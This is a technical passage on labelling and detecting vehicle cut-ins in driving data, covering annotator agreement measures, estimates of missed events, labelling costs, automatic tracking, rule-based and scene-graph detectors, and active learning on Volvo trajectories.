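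For the blind relabelling in their takeover study, Wang and Zhou report a kappa of 0.53 alongside the 79.4% agreement. Together, these figures imply chance agreement of about 56%, which is surprisingly high for five categories. If the relabelled clips had the same mix of categories as the whole dataset, chance agreement would be about 27% and kappa about 0.72. The audit may have compared only whether to keep or exclude each clip, which would give chance agreement of about 53%, or one category may have dominated the sample. In either case, the figures describe the general driving situation, and there is no separate agreement figure for the 82 sudden cut-ins.

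Even people who study annotation quality can confuse kappa with percent agreement. Saeeda and colleagues checked their own coding of the interviews and reported a kappa of 0.8 "corresponding to 80% agreement". By the formula, the two can be equal here only if chance agreement is zero. Chance agreement may be close to zero when people choose among dozens of codes, but it is much higher for a yes-or-no label.

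Kappa can be misleadingly low when very few clips fall into one of the categories. If two people review 50 candidate clips and each rejects one, but not the same one, they agree on 96% of the clips, yet kappa is slightly below zero. *TRACE* (2026), a study of how people work with AI controllers, reports that 98.1% of the raters' verdicts were the same and warns that kappa can approach zero in such cases despite raw agreement of over 90%. It is therefore best to publish all four counts from the two-by-two table, so that readers can calculate whichever measures they need.

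The counts also give a simpler measure, the number of shared marks divided by the average number of marks per person. In the cut-in example it is 50/100, or 0.5. This is the F1 score one person would get if the other's labels were the reference, and it doesn't depend on the number of empty clips. *Annotation of Car Trajectories based on Driving Patterns* (2017) used an overlap measure alongside kappa to compare two people who marked points on recorded car journeys.

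None of these measures covers timing. To measure it, a team should compare the two labellers' crossing times directly and report the typical and largest differences. The overlap between their labelled intervals is not enough, because two labellers can choose the same start and end but mark the crossing half a second apart.

Many driving datasets don't allow comparisons between independent annotators. In *NARRATE* (2026), an Australian dataset of driving events and explanations, about 85% of the labels come from one annotator. *TriDrive* (2026), a paper on forecasting and driver monitoring, replaced its two planned independent raters with a committee of five that discussed the cases. The committee may have made good decisions, but it left no separate answers for estimating agreement.

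### Estimating what both readers missed

Two independent readers can also reveal roughly how many cut-ins neither of them found. Suppose that reader A finds 90 cut-ins and reader B finds 80, of which 72 are the same. Reader B therefore found 72 of A's 90, or 80%. If B is equally good at finding the cut-ins that A missed, then B's 80 are 80% of all the cut-ins, and the total is 100. In general,

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 90 × 80 / 72 = 100.

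Together the readers found 90 + 80 − 72 = 98 different cut-ins, so they missed about two of the estimated 100. The estimate also gives each reader's recall, 90% for A and 80% for B, even though the true number of cut-ins is unknown. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

In the kappa example, the estimated total is 100 × 100 / 50 = 200 cut-ins. The two readers found 150 between them, which suggests that both missed another 50. This assumes that every mark is a real cut-in. Suppose a third person checks the 100 clips that only one reader marked and rejects 40 of each reader's 50. Each reader then has 60 real cut-ins, 50 of them shared, and the estimate falls to 60 × 60 / 50 = 72. The team must therefore settle the disagreements before using the formula.

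Some cut-ins are hard for everyone to see, which is a bigger problem. Suppose there are 120 cut-ins, and both readers miss the 20 that happen in heavy spray. On the other 100, the readers do as before, finding 90 and 80 with 72 in common. The estimate is still 100, because the 20 missed cut-ins don't affect any of the counts.

The same bias appears, more mildly, whenever the readers find the same cases difficult. Let a and b be the readers' chances of finding a particular cut-in. If N is the true total, the formula gives on average about

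N × mean(a) × mean(b) / mean(a × b).

When a and b tend to be high for the same cut-ins and low for the others, mean(a × b) is larger than mean(a) × mean(b), and the estimate is too low. Suppose 80 of 100 cut-ins are easy, and each reader finds 95% of those but only 30% of the 20 hard ones. Each reader then finds 82, about 74 of which the other also finds, and the estimate is about 91 instead of 100. The estimate would be too high if the readers were good at finding different cut-ins, but two people with the same training, screen and video usually struggle with the same clips.

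The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. A team can improve it by estimating separately for each condition, such as day and night, provided the readers find some cut-ins in each. The team can also give one reader the video and the other the plotted tracks, so they are less likely to miss the same things. If both readers watch only the clips that a program flagged, the estimate does not cover the clips it rejected, which need to be sampled separately.

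### Four remedies and what they cost

Interviewees in Saeeda and colleagues' companion study recommended small trials, version control for the rules, several reviewers and regular checks of agreement. The table applies these recommendations to the cost model's 529 candidate clips, which contain 423 cut-ins, with six labellers. The amounts of work are assumptions, except where they follow from the cost model.

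| Remedy | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot round | All six label the same 20 clips, then meet for an hour | 15 |
| Written rulings | 30 decisions at 10 minutes each, and relabelling 5% of the cut-ins | 7 |
| Second reader for "cut-in or not" | 30 seconds per clip | 4 |
| Second reader for times and tracks | 5 minutes per cut-in | 35 |
| Adjudication | 2 minutes for each of the 106 clips in dispute | 4 |

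The cost model already includes the adjudication and the second reader for "cut-in or not". Adding the pilot and the written rulings would raise the total from 117 hours to 139, which adds about $440 at $20 an hour.

A pilot round shows which rules people interpret differently, before anyone has applied them to hundreds of clips. Twenty clips are too few for a reliable kappa, but enough to reveal disagreements about questions such as where a lane change begins. Including borderline cases on purpose helps, because a random 20 may not contain any. The pilot can also replace some of the eight hours of training.

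Written rulings keep labels consistent over time. Each time the team decides a doubtful case, someone adds the ruling and its date to the labelling instructions, and every label includes the version of the instructions the annotator followed. If a ruling changes how to treat merges, the team can pick out the merges labelled under the old version. Without version numbers, the team would have to review all 423 cut-ins, which would take about 14 hours at two minutes each.

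Double reading catches slips and provides the counts for kappa and for the estimate of missed cut-ins. The second reader has to work without seeing the first reader's answer. Penquitt and colleagues compared answers with and without a suggested class and found that a suggestion could bias annotators towards confirming it. The effect was clear in one collection of everyday photographs but weak or absent in KITTI, so it may be small when the choice is obvious, which it is not for borderline cut-ins. An expert interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues also described annotators who trusted automatic labels too much and simply approved them.

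A second reading takes little time for the basic decision but much longer for the details. A second person would need 35 hours to time all 423 cut-ins, but only about three and a half to time a random tenth. That sample is enough to show whether the two readers' crossing times typically differ by a tenth of a second or by half a second, and the team can time more cut-ins if the differences are large. If people watch all 18,000 clips instead of only the candidates, even the basic second reading takes 150 hours.

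In adjudication, a third person decides the disputed cases. This improves the final labels and shows whether the disagreements come from carelessness or from an unclear rule. If a rule is unclear, the team should write a new ruling, or the same dispute will return. The team should also keep both readers' original answers, because agreement calculated after adjudication is always perfect. Adjudication does not correct clips on which both readers made the same mistake.

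Avoiding duplicate work can free up some of the extra hours. For *DriveDNA*, five annotators reviewed 36,488 possible lane changes that a program had flagged, of which 61.2% were real. Many of the flagged stretches overlapped, so the annotators watched those together and gave each group one verdict, which halved the reviewing effort. But a single wrong verdict then applies to every stretch in the group.

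## Finding cut-ins with automatic tracks and written rules

Programs can do much of the work costed so far by producing the tracks and searching them for cut-ins, leaving people to check the results. The search rules can be short, but they fail when the tracks are wrong.

### Tracks without hand-drawn boxes

An automated vehicle's software has to track other vehicles live, using only the sensor data recorded so far. A program that labels a finished recording can also use later frames, which helps when something blocks the view. Suppose a van hides the car in the motorway example from 0.8 s to 2.8 s. The car was driving straight when last detected, so a live tracker predicts that it will reappear in its original lane. It reappears 2.1 m further left, and the tracker may label it as a new vehicle. An offline program has the car's positions before and after the gap and can connect them. Even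 a straight line between the two positions gives 2.46 s as the time the car's centre crosses the marking, compared with the true time of 2.50 s.

*MotionSync* (Ahuja, Sai Sudhakar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind from the chipmaker Qualcomm. A live tracker runs first and stores its tracks. After the recording ends, a second program works backwards through each track and corrects every position using later ones, a method called Rauch-Tung-Striebel smoothing. It also fills gaps, after testing whether a real vehicle could have made the movement, and deletes "ghost" tracks whose laser points don't look like the object they are supposed to be.

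To test the labels, the team trained a detector on automatic labels plus a quarter of the human labels in a Waymo dataset. It scored 96.9% of what it did with all the human labels. With only a tenth of the human labels, the backward pass raised the score by 3.3 points compared with using labels from the live tracker alone.

That is good evidence for using automatic labels to train detectors, which can tolerate scattered errors. It is weaker evidence for using the labels to time a cut-in. Ahuja and colleagues smooth positions less on tracks that mostly turn, because their method would otherwise flatten the turns. A motorway lane change like the one in the example turns the car by only about 3°, so its track may not get this lighter smoothing.

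Long gaps are also harder to fill than short ones. *BeyondSight* (2026) reports position errors for labels that a program filled in for hidden objects in nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore. The average error was 0.14 m over the first two seconds, 0.52 m from two to four seconds and 1.11 m from four to six. The error averaged 0.24 m where the program could interpolate between two sightings and 0.56 m where it had to extrapolate. About half of the labels were for stationary objects, which are easy to label. For objects moving straight ahead, the average error was 1.09 m, though much of it probably lies along the direction of travel.

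Tracks from drone video, as in highD, avoid most of these gaps because vehicles rarely hide each other when seen from above. *Drones as Annotators* (Zhu, Wang and Feng, 2026) describes how such tracks are made. A drone hovered 400 feet (about 120 m) above an intersection. One program detected the vehicles in each frame, and another linked the detections. Further steps reduced noise, filled short gaps and removed false detections. The team then matched the video to an aerial map to convert pixels into metres.

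Drone tracks are well suited to finding cut-ins. The lanes stay in the same place in the picture, so someone can mark them once, and any vehicle in view can serve as the ego vehicle. But a drone covers only one stretch of road, and each vehicle soon leaves the picture. A drone also can't help with recordings that a test car has already made elsewhere.

### How automatic boxes compare with human ones

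According to *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), large labelling operations already use offline programs to cut costs, but these programs make unpredictable errors, which makes human review slow. Most comparisons can't measure how large the errors are because they use human labels as the ground truth.

Zhu and colleagues found a way round the problem. One vehicle that drove through their intersection carried its own laser scanner, and matching its scans to a map gave its position in each frame. The manufacturer's specifications gave its size. The team could therefore measure the errors of both programs and people over 447 frames:

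| Source of the boxes | Average position error | Average heading error | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone video placed on the map | 0.42 m | 3.3° | 57.9% |
| Drone video plus a car's laser scanner | 0.41 m | 3.1° | 73.2% |
| Human annotators | 0.24 m | 1.2° | 87.9% |

Average precision is a score for the boxes as a whole. Here a box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box, seen from above, is at least 70% of the total area the two boxes cover.

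People were clearly more accurate, but they could also see the drone's detections and the scans from roadside units, and their boxes went through three rounds of review. If the position error were entirely sideways, an error of 0.41 m would shift the crossing time in the motorway example by 0.35 s, and 0.24 m would shift it by 0.21 s. The laser scanner hardly improved the position, so it must mainly have corrected the size of the boxes. A team that needs only vehicle positions could probably use the drone alone. However, these figures come from one vehicle at one intersection.

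Older studies had suggested that programs were already as good as people at labelling vehicles. For *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021), 12 experienced annotators relabelled vehicles in five Waymo recordings. Measured in the same way, from above, their boxes overlapped by about 88% on average. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, that equals shifting the box by 29 cm lengthwise or 11 cm sideways. The paper judged its automatic labels about as good as the human ones. *Once Detected, Never Lost* (2023) reported that an offline detector scored 5.79 points higher than people at a stricter threshold, where people scored 60.49.

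Both comparisons used Waymo's official labels as the truth. People drew those labels too, and a detector trained on them can pick up the labellers' habits, such as how tightly they fit a box. This may explain why the programs did so well in these comparisons and worse against the reference vehicle. Zhu and colleagues' method also needs no training, so it had no human boxes to learn from.

An average can also hide the cases that matter for cut-ins. *DetZero* (2023) outperformed the average human labels but labelled fewer distant pedestrians. A program that likewise labels fewer distant cars will miss the start of some cut-ins. Results can also vary from scene to scene. In examples from *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025), one program drew more accurate boxes than humans did in a daytime street scene, while another program labelled a train as a bus at night.

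### A cut-in detector, step by step

Once the tracks exist, a program can search them for cut-ins. *Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Manders and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that is a good model because it separates describing the traffic from searching it. A program tags every moment of the recording with labels such as "changing lane left" for a vehicle or "highway" for the road. A cut-in is then a pattern of tags in which another vehicle is changing lanes and, partway through, becomes the ego vehicle's leader, while the ego vehicle stays in its lane. To search for a different manoeuvre, an engineer only has to write a new pattern, as long as the existing tags cover it.

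The pseudocode below follows the same logic, with the gap limit and crossing point from the specimen labelling instruction.

```
for each track c other than the ego vehicle:
    smooth its positions and fill short gaps
    d = distance of c's centre inside the ego lane,
        from the nearer marking (negative if outside)
    for each time k when d changes from negative to positive:
        start = last time before k when c had moved less than
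                0.25 m sideways in the past second
        end   = first time after k when c will move less than
                0.25 m sideways in the next second
        reject if the ego vehicle changes lanes from start to end
        reject if c is behind the ego vehicle or over 5 s ahead
        reject if another vehicle in the ego lane is between them
        cross = first time after start when c's front tyre is
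                0.3 m past the marking
        save c, start, cross, end
        save gap, closing speed, TTC and headway at cross
merge saved cut-ins with the same track and overlapping times
```

Smoothing must come first, because jitter can move a car's centre back and forth across the lane marking several times in one lane change. If some jitter remains, the program saves the same cut-in more than once, and the last line merges the copies. The value d assigns the car to a lane, and a change in its sign marks the crossing. The three rejections ensure that the car has become the new leader and that the ego vehicle did not create the pattern by moving over.

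In the motorway example, the car's centre starts 1.75 m outside the ego lane, and the car is 1.8 m wide. With ten positions a second, the program finds the following:

| Time | Car's centre | Gap | What the program records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s | 1.52 m outside | 28.0 m | Start: 0.23 m of movement in the past second |
| 2.0 s | 0.58 m outside | 20.0 m | Crossing: front tyre 0.32 m past the marking |
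| 2.5 s | 0.01 m inside | 15.1 m | d turns positive; the car is the new leader |
| 3.8 s | 1.53 m inside | 8.3 m | End: 0.22 m of movement in the next second |

The output is a cut-in by track 17 from 1.2 s to 3.8 s, with a crossing at 2.0 s, a gap of 20 m, a closing speed of 10 m/s, a TTC of 2.0 s and a headway of 0.67 s. Under the specimen instruction, the cut-in starts at 1.0 s and ends at about 4.0 s. Measuring movement over a whole second trims 0.2 s from each end, but the crossing time and the parameters do not change.

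The tags for the same cut-in look like this:

| | 1.2 s to 2.5 s | 2.5 s to 3.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Car's movement | Changing lane left | Changing lane left |
| Car's position | Right of the ego vehicle | Same lane as the ego vehicle |
| Car's role | No leader | Leader |
| Ego vehicle | Following lane | Following lane |
| Road | Highway | Highway |

De Gelder and colleagues also require the car to be more than a tenth of a lane width from the marking at both the start and the end of the lane change, which the pseudocode leaves out. Without this rule, the start and end for a car that drifts over at 0.2 m/s would both fall next to the moment when its centre crosses the marking, because the car never moves 0.25 m in a second. If a vehicle crosses several lanes in one go, they set the start and end at half a lane width from the marking.

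Reichenbächer and colleagues use a simpler rule. Their program detects when the identity of the vehicle directly ahead changes, and they assume the lane change lasted from one second before that moment to one second after. In the example, that is 1.5 s to 3.5 s, a third shorter than the real manoeuvre. They compared the times with video and found them satisfactory in most cases. A fixed duration is fine for finding cut-ins but can't be used to study how long they take.

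### How well the rules work

De Gelder and colleagues tried their method on four hours of driving, mostly on motorways, in a car with a camera and three radars. The program found 33 of 36 cut-ins and raised three false alarms, so precision, recall and F1 were all 92%. With only 36 cut-ins, the true recall could be from about 78% to 97%. The drive averaged nine cut-ins an hour, nearly twice the rate de Gelder and Op den Camp later found with the same method in 63 hours of Dutch driving, so these four hours were probably busier than usual.

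*DriveDNA*, from July 2026, includes a much larger check. Volunteers made its recordings with small devices mounted behind the windscreens of their own cars, which spanned 115 models. Annotators reviewed every possible lane change, and for each of five other manoeuvres they watched about 1,000 random events that the rules had picked out.

| Manoeuvre | Events checked | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | 999 | 99.6% |
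| Speeding up | 999 | 98.6% |
| Following another vehicle | 1,000 | 96.8% |
| Driving round a curve | 1,000 | 95.9% |
| Turning at an intersection | 1,000 | 94.8% |
| Changing lanes | 36,488 | 61.2% |

The review left 22,322 lane changes. The project kept the 14,152 rejected candidates as examples of false alarms, which are useful for training a better detector.

These are the recording car's own lane changes, so the result is only an analogy for cut-ins. Cut-ins are likely to be harder to find, because a camera captures the markings beside its own car far more clearly than those beside a car 30 m ahead. On the other hand, the project used loose rules for lane changes because people were going to review every one. De Gelder and colleagues had stricter rules, better sensors and a single car, which probably explains much of the difference between 61% and 92%.

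False alarms add little to the cost if people review every clip. At this precision, viewing would cost 54 cents for each lane change found. False alarms do far more harm if a team puts the program's output into its statistics without review, because nearly four in ten of the lane changes it counts would be false.

The team also had to revise its rules to get high scores for the other manoeuvres. It changed them after seeing what the reviewers rejected, and went through three definitions of speeding up before the results were good enough. The rules were fitted to these recordings, so they might need revising again for others.

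### Describing traffic as a graph

Tracks don't record whether it was raining or the road was wet. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues, 2026) combines rules with information from video. It turns each frame into a scene graph, which lists the objects in view and the relations between them, such as "car 4 is in the right lane" and "car 4 is near the ego vehicle".

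The basic graph comes from a forward-facing camera. A detector finds the objects, a tracker links them across frames, and a projection onto the ground gives their rough positions. This version assumes every road has three lanes with the ego vehicle in the middle. When a dataset includes tracks or a map, the team adds positions and speeds from the tracks, then the real lanes from the map. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an AI model that answers questions about images, supplies the weather, the road surface condition and whether a school bus has its stop sign out. Its weather answers had an F1 of 0.94 against human labels.

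A cut-in from the right is then a sequence of three situations:

- A: the other vehicle is in the lane to the right, heading the same way and within a set distance, and the ego vehicle is moving.
- B: it is in the ego vehicle's lane, ahead but off to one side.
- C: it is in the ego vehicle's lane, directly ahead and within the set distance.

The team writes the sequence in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events:

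A ∧ (A U (B ∧ (B U (C ∧ F ¬C))))

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", U means "until" and F means "eventually". A must hold in every frame until B begins, B must hold until C begins, and C must end at some point. A standard checking program then finds every stretch of video that fits this pattern.

The researchers tested this on 850 recordings of 15 seconds from Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset. Argoverse 2 has no scenario labels, so they made their own benchmark by applying the same definition directly to the dataset's tracks and maps, which gave 64 cut-ins from the right. A detection counted as a match if it involved the correct vehicle and covered at least half of the cut-in's duration. The counts in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall.

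| Information in the graph | Cut-ins flagged | Also in the benchmark | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 46 | 18 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Video and tracks | 59 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Video, tracks and map | 53 | 50 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Adding the map removed six of the nine false alarms but did not help find any more cut-ins. The tracks made the most difference, so it would be harder to get the same results from dashcam video alone.

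These scores measure agreement with another set of rules, as Ramdhan and colleagues acknowledge. The benchmark uses the same definition as the method under test, and in the last two rows it also uses the same tracks, so both can make the same mistake without lowering the score. For example, the formula requires C to end, so if a car cuts in and is still close ahead when the 15 seconds run out, neither the method nor the benchmark counts it.

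The researchers checked 30 of the benchmark's car-following and cut-in scenarios by hand. Even if all 30 were right, the 3/n rule means that up to about 10% of the benchmark could be wrong. Checking scenarios already in the benchmark also can't reveal any that were left out.

The method is most useful for the details it adds to each cut-in, such as road conditions, weather and braking. Of 55 extracted cut-ins, seven took place on wet roads and none in rain or snow, and in three the vehicle ahead braked harder than 3 m/s². A team could use such a breakdown to decide where to record next.

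### Why the rules fail

Broken tracks are a major cause of missed cut-ins. Suppose the track of the car in the motorway example breaks at 2.3 s, and the tracker picks the car up again at 2.6 s under a new number. Track 17 ends outside the ego lane and track 18 begins inside it, so neither crosses the marking and the program misses the cut-in. In Ramdhan and colleagues' video tracks, 34% of the 4,494 road users had more than one track. On average, the longest track covered 64% of the time a road user was in view. Rules that a language model writes have the same weakness if they run on the same tracks.

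Swapped tracks can create false cut-ins. If a tracker swaps the identities of two cars driving side by side, each appears to jump a whole lane width between frames. At ten frames a second, that is a sideways speed of 35 m/s, which is easy to reject. Ahuja and colleagues' tracker does not link two detections if the sideways jump is too large for the distance the vehicle covers in one frame. The check has to come before any smoothing, because smoothing can turn an impossible jump into a believable lane change.

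Reichenbächer and colleagues limited their tests to straight roads because curves can make a car appear to be in the wrong lane. In their first trials, vehicles overtaking on the outside of a bend sometimes triggered a false change of leader.

Inaccurate distances to the lane markings caused all three of de Gelder and colleagues' false alarms. If the program's estimate of a marking's direction is off by one degree, its estimate of the marking's position is off by 1.75 m at a distance of 100 m, so a car in the middle of the next lane appears to be on the line. Markings can also be missing from the data, as they were when glare blinded the camera while the car passed a flyover. For the ego vehicle's lane changes, de Gelder and colleagues bridge such gaps with the last measurement before the gap and the first one after it.

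Label quality can also depend on the car. On several Ford models in *DriveDNA*, faulty lane tracking made the car seem to drift sideways, and precision for lane changes was far below the average. A single precision figure for a mixed fleet can hide this, so precision is worth calculating for each model.

Written rules identify cut-ins less reliably without lane information. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Methodology of Driving Scenario Extraction Based on Vehicle Trajectory*, a master's thesis at Chalmers, applied rules to two datasets. For the nuScenes recordings, they used only vehicle positions, twice a second, so they had to infer lane changes from the shape of the path. For instance, they required a sideways shift of more than 1.8 m and a final offset of less than 1.6 m from the ego vehicle's path. Only 10 of the 23 cut-ins they found were real, a precision of 43%. The NGSIM data, from cameras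 above a straight American motorway, gives every vehicle's lane number ten times a second. In that dataset, they checked 80 cut-ins and cut-outs (where a vehicle leaves the lane ahead of another), and 72 of them, or 90%, were real. Busy city streets probably explain part of the gap, but Wang and Wu attribute most of it to the lane numbers.

Their thesis sets a TTC limit for both datasets, but for NGSIM it divides the distance by the speed of the vehicle behind, which gives the headway. This matters to anyone reusing the thresholds, because a 3 s limit on headway selects quite different cut-ins from a 3 s limit on TTC.

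Rules can misclassify borderline cases when they don't check what a car does after it enters the lane. Reichenbächer and colleagues' program counted a car that briefly entered the lane and then went back as a completed lane change, because it checked only for a change of leader. Their better rule required the vehicle to reach the middle of the new lane, but their data gave position within the lane only for the ego vehicle. Similarly, the pseudocode above can't tell a cut-in from a cut-through or an abandoned lane change, because it doesn't check whether the car settles in the lane.

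Thresholds that suit one dataset can discard real cut-ins in another. Alhuraish and colleagues require a sideways speed of at least 0.3 m/s at some point in the manoeuvre. A lorry that drifts over at a steady 0.25 m/s takes 14 s to change lanes and would be missed, although de Gelder and colleagues' rules could detect it. A simple test is to change each threshold a little and see how much the number of cut-ins changes. Zhu and colleagues varied the settings of their box-fitting program in the same way, and no single change moved the main scores by more than 3.7 points.

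Wang and Wu also tried replacing the written rules with a program that grouped paths by shape. The best grouping scored 0.17 on nuScenes and 0.47 on NGSIM, on a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall. They treated the results of their rules as the correct answers, so the grouping could not score higher than the rules. Still, the low scores suggest that the shape of a path alone doesn't identify a cut-in.

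### Why recall is seldom known

Measuring recall means searching the driving that the program did not flag, which few projects can afford. *DriveDNA* contains 975 hours of driving, and having two people watch it all would cost about $58,500 at the rates in the cost model. Wang and Wu judged it almost impossible to go through the NGSIM video second by second, so they reported only precision for their rules.

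Other checks avoid this work by answering a narrower question. Reichenbächer and colleagues looked for missed events as well as false alarms, but only in one-minute recordings that they had chosen to test particular functions. Ramdhan and colleagues measured recall against the cut-ins that another program had found, and their method found 78% of those. The 92% from de Gelder and colleagues is the closest of these figures to a true recall, but it is based on four hours of driving.

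Checking a sample of the driving that the program rejected is an affordable way to measure recall for ordinary cut-ins, but not for critical ones. If recall is around 90%, measuring it to within ten percentage points takes about 35 real cut-ins. If one cut-in in 1,000 is critical, finding 35 critical ones takes about 7,400 hours of driving at the Dutch cut-in rate, and viewing it all costs roughly $450,000.

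Recall for ordinary cut-ins is a poor substitute, because the misses are not random. In all three cut-ins that de Gelder and colleagues' program missed, the sensors had not detected the vehicle cutting in at the time. Another vehicle blocked the view in one case, and in the other two the vehicle cutting in came out of the blind spot beside the car. The cut-ins the program is most likely to miss therefore include some of the closest ones, just as Shams El Din had to leave out sideswipes.

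## Choosing which clips a person labels

Written rules produce long lists of possible cut-ins for people to check, but a program could probably decide many of them. Active learning aims to have people label only the hard ones. A program trains a classifier on a few labelled examples, then picks the unlabelled example whose label should improve the classifier most. A person labels it, the program retrains the classifier, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

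Jarl and colleagues tested this on the Volvo Cars trajectories. Their January 2023 study is small, but it deals with cut-ins directly, unlike most newer work on selecting driving data.

### Turning trajectories into short vectors

Each trajectory records another vehicle's position along and across the road over time. Trajectories vary in length, from one second to an hour in *A Deep Learning Framework for Generation and Analysis of Driving Scenario Trajectories*, an earlier paper from the same Volvo group. Most classifiers need inputs of equal length, so the first step is to convert each trajectory into a short, fixed-length vector called an embedding. Jarl and colleagues compared three ways of doing this.

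The first, mTSNE, starts by measuring how different every pair of trajectories is. It uses dynamic time warping, which can match one moment in a short trajectory to several in a longer one, so a quick cut-in and a slow one of the same shape come out as similar. If D_ij is the distance between trajectories i and j, mTSNE converts it to the probability that i would pick j as its neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−D_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k≠i exp(−D_ik² / 2σ_i²)

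Here σ_i sets how far i's neighbourhood extends. The program then places each trajectory as a point on a two-dimensional map so that the neighbour probabilities on the map match these as closely as possible.

A recurrent autoencoder has two neural networks. One processes the trajectory step by step and compresses it into 64 numbers, and the other is trained to rebuild the trajectory from them. The third method, a variational autoencoder, compresses each trajectory into a range of possible vectors and rebuilds it from one picked at random. The researchers suspect that this blurs the boundaries between classes, which would explain why this method did worst.

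### Entropy and margin

The classifier gives each trajectory a probability of being a cut-in, a drive-by on the left or a drive-by on the right. If p₁ is the highest of the three probabilities and p₂ the second highest, the two query formulas are

margin = p₁ − p₂

entropy = −Σ p × ln p, summed over all three classes.

The program queries either the clip with the smallest margin or the one with the highest entropy. For three invented clips, the results are:

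| Clip | Cut-in | Left drive-by | Right drive-by | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | **0.02** | 0.78 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | **1.09** |

Margin selects clip B, which is almost a tie between two classes. Entropy selects clip C, because all three classes are still plausible and its entropy is close to the maximum of ln 3, or 1.10. Neither formula selects clip A. With only two classes, such as "cut-in" and "not a cut-in", both formulas always select the clip whose class probabilities are closest to 0.5.

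Neither formula takes danger into account. They also can't find a clip that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

### The Volvo experiment

Jarl and colleagues started with ten labelled trajectories and a pool of unlabelled ones, and measured F1 on a separate test set after each query. They removed some cut-ins to create versions of the data in which cut-ins were rarer, and averaged every result over ten runs. The last column below is the stated share multiplied by the size of the test set.

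| Stated share of cut-ins | Labelled at the start | Pool | Test set | Cut-ins in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 10 | 2,211 | 615 | about 205 |
| 10% | 10 | 1,769 | 492 | about 49 |
| 5% | 10 | 1,563 | 435 | about 22 |

They tried two classifiers. One was a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The other was a small neural network.

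| Embedding and classifier | 33% cut-ins | 10% cut-ins | 5% cut-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| mTSNE, SVM | F1 near 1 within 25 queries | Same | Same |
| Autoencoder, SVM | Above 0.8 after about 225 | Same | About 0.7 after 200 |
| Autoencoder, neural network | Not stated | Above 0.9 after about 125 | Not stated |
| Variational autoencoder, SVM | About 0.8 within 25 | About 0.8 after 250 | About 0.6 after 250 |

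At half a minute per clip, a person could give 25 answers in less than 15 minutes. The result is impressive, but there are several reasons not to expect it elsewhere.

The embedding probably contributes more than the queries do. On the mTSNE map, the three classes form well-separated groups, so a few labels in each group are nearly enough. Queries still help when one group is small. If 5% of trajectories are cut-ins, 25 random picks have a 28% chance of containing none. But with the neural network, entropy and margin queries did not clearly beat random selection. The network was also the better classifier for the autoencoder's vectors, so a team using that combination could have labelled about 125 random trajectories and done about as well as with queries.

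The paper also contradicts itself about rare cut-ins. It describes performance at 5% as poor "in all cases", but this fits only the two autoencoders, since the paper reports an F1 near 1 for mTSNE at every share.

The 5% test set has only about 22 cut-ins, so even the good result is uncertain. If the classifier found all 22, its true recall could still be as low as 86% by the 3/n rule. Averaging ten runs reduces the effect of which examples each run started with, but it doesn't add any cut-ins.

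The autoencoders may have found hardly any cut-ins, despite scoring 0.6 to 0.7 at 5%. If F1 here is a plain average over the three classes, a classifier that recognised every drive-by but no cut-ins would score 0.67.

The stated shares don't quite match the set sizes either. A third of the largest test set is cut-ins, which leaves 410 drive-bys. If the team removed only cut-ins to make the other versions, the middle test set of 492 trajectories includes 82 cut-ins, or 17% rather than the stated 10%. The middle result may therefore come from an easier mix than reported.

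The experiment also left out much of what makes labelling difficult. Volvo's experts had already labelled everything, so each query looked up a stored answer, with no labeller who could be tired, unsure or inconsistent. Every trajectory was either a cut-in or a drive-by. Real recordings also contain broken tracks, abandoned lane changes and vehicles that do nothing of interest, and cut-ins make up a smaller share of them.

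Even if the method worked as well in practice, it would reduce only part of the labelling cost. For each query, a person assigns a trajectory to a class. Someone still has to mark the start, line crossing and end of each cut-in, which costs more than viewing good candidate clips.

### Searching for an unknown class

A classifier can only choose among the classes in its training labels. Jarl and colleagues wanted to know whether active learning could also find a type of manoeuvre that nobody had thought to label. They reasoned that once a classifier has been trained on enough examples of the known classes, the trajectories it is still least certain about should mostly belong to other classes.

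To test this, they treated cut-ins as the unknown class. They trained the classifier only on left and right drive-bys, used the version of the data with 10% cut-ins, and counted how many cut-ins turned up in 330 queries. Random selection should find about 33, or about 55 if the true share was 17%. Entropy and margin both found more cut-ins than random selection with the SVM and mTSNE, but did little better than random with the neural network. The researchers suggest that the SVM learns the known classes quickly, while the network still needs more drive-bys.

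This is encouraging, but a manoeuvre that occurs once in 10,000 trajectories would be much harder to find than a class that makes up a tenth of the data. The classifier might label the rare manoeuvre a drive-by with high confidence.

The queries also picked out several double cut-ins and decelerating cut-ins, which the paper describes as rare, and this may be more useful for verification. The paper shows examples but doesn't count them, so it isn't clear how much better than chance the queries did. Still, a list of uncertain clips would be a good source of borderline cases for a pilot round.

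### What happens when new recordings arrive

mTSNE, the best embedding in the study, is also the hardest to keep using because it has no formula for placing a new trajectory on an existing map. It arranges all the trajectories together, so after adding a week of recordings, the team has to calculate the new distances and arrange everything again. The old points can move, and a classifier trained on the old coordinates then no longer works. The team can keep the labels, because they belong to the trajectories, but must retrain the classifier on the new map.

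The number of pairwise distances also grows with the square of the number of trajectories. The largest Volvo dataset has 2,836 trajectories, which form about 4 million pairs, while 100,000 trajectories would form about 5 billion.

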